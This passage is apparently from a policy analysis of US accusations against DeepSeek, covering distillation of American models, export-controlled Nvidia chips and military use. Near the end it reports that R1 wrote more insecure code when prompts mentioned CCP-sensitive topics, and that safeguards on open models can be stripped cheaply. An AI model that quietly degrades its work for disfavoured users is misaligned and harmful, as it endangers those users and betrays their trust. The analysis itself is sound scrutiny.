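
The only rule the committee quoted in this finding comes from OpenAI's terms of use. Toner describes a breach of such terms as a contractual violation. A claim of theft needs a further legal basis, usually trade secrets law. Toner suggests that distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

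In a Just Security article, the author argues for sanctioning DeepSeek but calls it a "novel question" whether model outputs obtained in this way are trade secrets. The author thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may fit better because the Chinese labs used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. On that theory, the offence would be how DeepSeek got access, regardless of what it did with the outputs. American prosecutors would also struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China under any statute.

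Some advocates of tougher action have asked Congress for new laws. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended in May 2025 that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil models in breach of their terms. The two House chairmen were still asking for penalties in their joint report of November 2026. These requests suggest that existing law doesn't clearly cover the conduct. The committee's description of it as "unlawful" was therefore a legal theory, and the committee cited no court ruling to support it.

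Critics also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, possibly against many websites' terms. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". A writer in Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue American labs in American courts, and that the Chinese labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts. The deception is a real difference, but if training on someone else's text against their terms is theft, DeepSeek is not the only company that has done it.

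### DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the Nature paper, published on 17 September 2025, five months after the committee's report. Guo and colleagues explain that they started from the V3 base model and had it attempt problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. They rewarded it for correct answers instead of showing it worked examples. This method, reinforcement learning, produced a model they called R1-Zero.

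R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. The researchers therefore had it solve thousands of problems several times each and kept the correct, readable solutions. V3 and human annotators rewrote these, and the researchers used the rewritten solutions to start training R1. Later they gathered about 600,000 reasoning examples from an intermediate version of the model, using V3 to grade answers that a simple program couldn't check, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. By this account, DeepSeek did use distillation and automated grading, but it used its own models for both.

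The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's models contributed indirectly to V3's base model. They trained it on web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written. They say they did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown", the last phase of that training. DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's own news story.

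These denials cover only the base model's training text and copied reasoning, but OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models to grade and filter data. DeepSeek trained R1 on some of the fine-tuning data it had prepared for V3, and the statement about web pages and e-books does not cover that data.

The referees could assess the method but not the training data, which DeepSeek did not publish. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a critic of the study, objects to this opacity. But Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be certain that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought the results of other labs' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's recipe showed that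 it probably worked well enough without such examples.

Guo and colleagues report an experiment on this point with a small Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024. The model could not have learned from the reasoning of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out the following month. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 competition problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's standard version. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without a reasoning model as its teacher, but it does not show how DeepSeek trained R1, which is almost a hundred times larger and solved 79.8% of the problems.

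### The companies' disclosures of 2026

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026 and accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. In a passage quoted by Just Security, it wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect model outputs automatically and had disguised their access by going through third parties.

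Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. It attributed each campaign with "high confidence" using network addresses, request data and other indicators, and says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the lab.

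| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |

DeepSeek's share was thus about 1% of the total. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, calls its use of Claude "actually quite small" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, though he says the labs may have had other usage that nobody tracked. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones would be a useful addition to a set of that size. Anthropic did not say how many of the exchanges were used to train a DeepSeek model, or which model.

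The content of DeepSeek's prompts matters as much as their number. They asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to score answers against a rubric, which matches the two uses OpenAI had described in 2025. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and it used the post to argue for export controls. Still, two companies have now independently reported similar conduct on their own systems, and Anthropic says industry partners corroborated some of its attributions. All of this is hard to explain as an accident of training on the open web.

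Anthropic also saw DeepSeek use Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. If so, some of the censorship in DeepSeek's weights is deliberate, not just a result of censored training text. Chinese law would still be enough to explain why DeepSeek did this.

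None of the February disclosures settles how DeepSeek trained the original R1, but officials and witnesses soon treated the question as settled. In April, Yusuf Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, told the committee that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". In his next sentence, he referred to a paper in which DeepSeek described using "external data", which is not the same as the output of an American model. That month, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, also named China in a memo on distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International.

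### The security agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI backed the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek and five other firms. The agencies state that DeepSeek has run "organized campaigns since at least 2024" to train R1 and V3. They describe distillation as the core of the six companies' strategy.

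This is the most authoritative support the committee's third finding has received. The agencies have access to intelligence that the committee did not cite in 2025, and they state the distillation as fact. But their section on DeepSeek includes no account records or request logs, so outsiders cannot check their claim, just as they could not check OpenAI's letter.

The agencies also wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is weak evidence for Moolenaar's claim that DeepSeek belongs to the Party's "arsenal", because a government can know what its companies are doing, and even welcome it, without having ordered it. The agencies also hedged the statement with "likely" and applied it to all six companies together, so it gives little information about DeepSeek in particular.

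Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the detail on each company "unusually specific", but some of the dates for DeepSeek don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after that, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and late September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek could have used those two only for later versions, such as its updates to V3 in the second half of 2025.

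The agencies may have meant "R1 and V3" to include all later versions, in which case their list could be a fair record of what DeepSeek did during 2025. But the list is poor evidence about the R1 that the committee was investigating. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to that model, but neither is a reasoning model. The list does not include o1, the reasoning model OpenAI offered while DeepSeek was finishing R1. The advisory therefore supports the general charge of distillation better than the specific charge that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning to build the first R1.

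Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry responded the next day, urging Washington to stop "making unfounded accusations and smearing China", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation. In the remarks China Daily reported, she did not respond to the details about DeepSeek.

### How much distillation explains

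Even if DeepSeek distilled American models, this may not be the main reason for its success. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and thinks they get some benefit from it, but considers it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. Toner also points to other factors, including the inventiveness of Chinese engineers. This conflicts with the agencies' view that distillation is the core of the companies' development. Anthropic falls between the two, saying that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities.

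No one outside DeepSeek can directly measure how much any distillation helped its models. As Just Security acknowledges, the effect depends on which skills a lab extracts and how well it can use the material. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that using the strongest American models as graders during reinforcement learning gives a large boost, because such grading is messy and the models are expensive to run. The models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers improved greatly, which is a reason not to dismiss distillation. But they were much smaller than R1, so their gains may not carry over to a model of its size.

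Toner's view seems the most reasonable on the public evidence. DeepSeek probably gained something from American models, but it did more than copy them, because it also published a method that other labs have found to work. Sun told Scientific American that almost all the reinforcement learning research on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

Distillation also has an ordinary commercial explanation. In Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, Kevin Xu argues that independent Chinese labs distil because they are short of good data, while labs inside large technology groups can use their sister businesses' data. The agencies later accused Alibaba too, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. But DeepSeek was not part of a large technology group when it built R1, so it would have had this reason to distil whether or not anyone in Beijing wanted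 it to.

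## Which chips DeepSeek used and whether China's military uses its models

Moolenaar's charge that DeepSeek was designed to "subvert U.S. law" comes from the committee's fourth finding, that the company uses Nvidia chips the United States restricts. Whether a shipment broke the law depends on its date, because a chip that needs a licence today may have been legal to sell to China when DeepSeek bought it.

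### The estimate of 60,000 chips

The committee took its figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated which Nvidia chips DeepSeek could use. The total of 60,000 chips was estimated from outside the company rather than counted.

| Chip | Estimated number | Date from which sale to China needed a licence | Could DeepSeek have bought it lawfully without one? |
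|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | August 2022 | Yes, before that date |
| H100 | 10,000 | August 2022, before general sale | No, if shipped to China |
| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 | Yes, before that date |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 | Yes, before that date |

The US government first restricted the A100 and H100 by letter to Nvidia. In October 2022 it issued rules covering every AI chip at least as capable as the A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia then made the H800, which the analyst Gregory Allen described to the House science committee as a degraded H100 built to comply with those rules. The government restricted the H800 too a year later, and Nvidia brought out the H20.

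Up to 50,000 of the 60,000 chips could therefore have reached DeepSeek lawfully. The A100s almost certainly did, since High-Flyer bought them in 2021, according to SemiAnalysis, as cited by Wccftech. Nobody has published purchase dates for the H800s and H20s. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, could not have gone to China legally without a licence, and DeepSeek might have rented some of those abroad.

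Half of the estimate consists of H20s, which the government restricted only days before the committee published its report. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. In its recommendations, the committee still asked for export controls to cover the H20. So the committee was right about the restrictions when it wrote that DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted", but this doesn't show that DeepSeek broke them.

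DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It trained R1 on 512 H800s over about 80 hours and used A100s for early experiments, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade US export controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia had an interest in saying this, but the official offered no public evidence against it.

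### The Singapore case

The committee's most specific evidence of smuggling was a criminal case in which, it wrote, Singapore had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek". The Reuters story cited in its footnote does not support this. The Star's version, *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips* (2025), reports that the charge was fraud and attributes the DeepSeek connection to local media.

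Prosecutors accused the men of lying to American server makers by promising that the servers would go only to authorised end users, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*. The committee pointed out that the arrests came "immediately after" Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote a letter about smuggling through Singapore. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the investigation followed an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any country.

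The committee found it suspicious that Nvidia billed a large share of its sales to Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Singapore's government attributed the gap to an ordinary business practice, in which companies pay through their Singapore offices for equipment they install elsewhere. The gap can't show whether any of that equipment later went to China.

By 13 November 2026, the Singapore case had grown to include charges against five people and six companies. The fraud charges cover November 2023 to February 2025 and involve servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, held senior posts at two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International. Investigators traced servers to Malaysia, but AsiaOne describes their final destination as unknown. Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, is contesting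 all the charges against him (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*), and the cases are still pending. The reported charges are about what the defendants told their suppliers, though a trial might yet show that some of the servers reached DeepSeek.

Congress has since turned to another Singapore company, the cloud provider Megaspeed. House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed for twelve hours on 1 December 2026. He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed export law and had not knowingly diverted chips to China (Associated Press, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). The Senate held a public hearing two days later (Edser, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

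### Blackwell chips and V4

The evidence that DeepSeek used restricted chips is much stronger for V4, which it released in April 2026, a year after the committee's report. The chips are Blackwells, the generation after the H100 and related chips. Nvidia needs a licence to sell them to China, and nobody has reported that it received one.

In December 2025 the news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that smugglers had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in data centres outside China, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. DeepSeek was using those chips to develop its next model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it, but would follow up any tips.

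A senior Trump administration official made a similar claim in February 2026, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used them. But the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, the Deccan Herald reported. China's embassy in Washington criticised the politicisation of trade, according to Ground News.

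The first technical evidence came on 12 November 2026 from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs. The analysis, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, uses only the weights that DeepSeek and other companies have published.

Before training begins, software sets a model's weights to random-looking numbers. These numbers depend on a starting number, called the seed, and on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Training changes the weights, but a faint trace of the original numbers can remain. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for the one that best reproduced that trace.

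V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, best matched a chip with 148 cores, the number in Nvidia's B200 and B300. V4-Pro best matched one with 152 cores, the number in the GB200 and GB300. All four are Blackwell chips. A search this large will produce some matches by luck, and DePue calculated that the best of them should reach about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation). For the six Chinese models in the study that matched Blackwell chips, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

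DePue confirmed the V4-Flash match on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out specially configured AMD hardware, the only alternative identified. For V4-Pro, DePue considers AMD hardware very unlikely but has not ruled it out.

The trace shows which kind of chip created the model's starting numbers. A lab could create them on one machine and train the model on others, so DePue says the result is evidence that DeepSeek trained on Blackwell, but not proof. Switching to another type of chip for training would be strange, though, and the simplest explanation is that DeepSeek used Blackwell throughout. If so, DePue estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips two to three months.

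The method can't show whether the committee's original allegation is true, because it can't distinguish the H800 from the H100. It matches V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, to the older Hopper generation, which includes both chips.

DePue also doesn't claim to know where the Blackwell chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Someone very probably violated export controls if the chips were in Inner Mongolia, but DeepSeek may have done nothing illegal if it rented them in a foreign data centre. Chinese companies do use chips this way, and DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance.

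The committee recommended controls on remote access in April 2025. In November 2026, Moolenaar and two other House chairmen were still urging Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026), which suggests that existing law leaves at least some remote access unrestricted. Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries before Washington tightened its guidance, and they don't have to return them, according to The Blaze.

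DeepSeek very probably used Blackwell chips for V4, then, but the claim that it had them smuggled into China still depends on anonymous sources.

### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

On 28 January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek. He said that Nvidia's "extensive technical support" had helped DeepSeek reach the frontier of AI, and that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), now used DeepSeek's models (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

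Moolenaar relied on records that Nvidia had given the committee. According to the letter, Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train V3 efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and Nvidia staff boasted internally that the training took only 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. Bloomberg quoted the term "co-design" in its headline, *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

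But both passages also appear in the technical report that DeepSeek published with V3 in December 2024, where DeepSeek's researchers are describing their own work. Nvidia's staff may have been quoting that report. Nvidia may well have given DeepSeek a lot of help, as chipmakers often do for important customers, but these quotations are weak evidence of it. The letter is more convincing about Nvidia's commercial interest. Nvidia proposed packaging DeepSeek's model for its business customers, and used R1 to write code for its own chips.

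The letter also makes the smuggling allegation less important in explaining R1. Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get nearly frontier performance out of H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. If that is right, DeepSeek did not need smuggled H100s to build the model that alarmed Washington. Nvidia's help may defeat the purpose of export controls, but Moolenaar did not accuse the company of breaking the law by providing it.

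He also conceded that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist when Nvidia worked with it, and that "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor". He blamed this on military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, which in his view makes the two impossible to tell apart. He therefore asked Lutnick to tighten the conditions on sales of the H200, which the administration had just agreed to let into China and which is more powerful than any chip in the SemiAnalysis estimate.

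Huang had said in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chips, arguing that no army would depend on technology that a rival could cut off. That argument is reasonable for chips, but it doesn't apply to DeepSeek's weights, because they are Chinese and nobody can take them back once the PLA has downloaded them.

### The PLA's use of the models

The PLA appears to use DeepSeek. Moolenaar's letter cites reports that military hospitals and defence mobilisation planners have deployed its models. One of his sources, an article by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls these uses "non-combat duties" in its title. The article came out in March 2025, three weeks before the committee's report, but the report does not cite it.

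The letter's main source is an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation study of procurement documents and state media. According to Moolenaar's summary, the PLA was adopting and testing DeepSeek-based tools for command and intelligence work, and Chinese police were building the models into surveillance systems. In its own investigation, published the same month, Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. It also described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that ran on a DeepSeek model.

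A tender shows what the military wants to buy, but not what it gets or whether DeepSeek is the seller. A hospital, an arms company or a contractor can use the open weights without telling DeepSeek. A customer's purchases are not evidence of the developer's loyalties, though Moolenaar wrote that the procurement records "confirm DeepSeek is a CCP-aligned AI company".

Militaries and military researchers also use American open models. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its terms. Military researchers can download an open model without the developer's involvement, so downloads alone don't prove that the developer works for the military. The comparison with DeepSeek is imperfect, because R1's licence doesn't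 ban military use and Meta isn't subject to Chinese law.

The claim that DeepSeek itself works for the military comes mainly from the State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025. The official said DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, that this support went beyond making its models freely available, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The official also said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the PLA and the defence industry.

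If this is true, it is the best evidence for Moolenaar's word "weapon", because it describes work that DeepSeek chose to do. But the official was anonymous and published no contract, and Reuters could not verify the procurement data. Seven months later, Moolenaar's letter described the PLA's use of DeepSeek's models without citing any contract between the two. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee, published in November 2026, includes an annex on the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, an AI company that competes with DeepSeek. The committees may have more on DeepSeek in their classified annex.

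### Hackers and insecure code

Hackers can use the weights as easily as soldiers can, as the attack on South Korean banks showed. The two House committees note that users can strip the safeguards from an open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They name a Zhipu model, not a DeepSeek one, as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

Attackers can also use closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Misuse of open models is harder to stop, though, because Anthropic could close the group's accounts, but DeepSeek can't cut off someone who runs its model on their own computer.

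Moolenaar's letter also raises the possibility that the model itself could harm its users. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own computers and asked it to write code. When the prompts mentioned subjects the Party considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. It produced such flaws about 19% of the time without these words and about 27% in the worst case.

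If this were deliberate, it would be close to a real weapon, because it would make software written by the Party's critics easier to break into. But Moolenaar acknowledged that CrowdStrike could not determine the cause. Training a model to avoid certain subjects may also make it worse at unrelated tasks that mention them. Sabotage would also be an odd explanation, because the flaw appears only when a programmer mentions Falun Gong in a request for code, and few of the Party's targets would do that.
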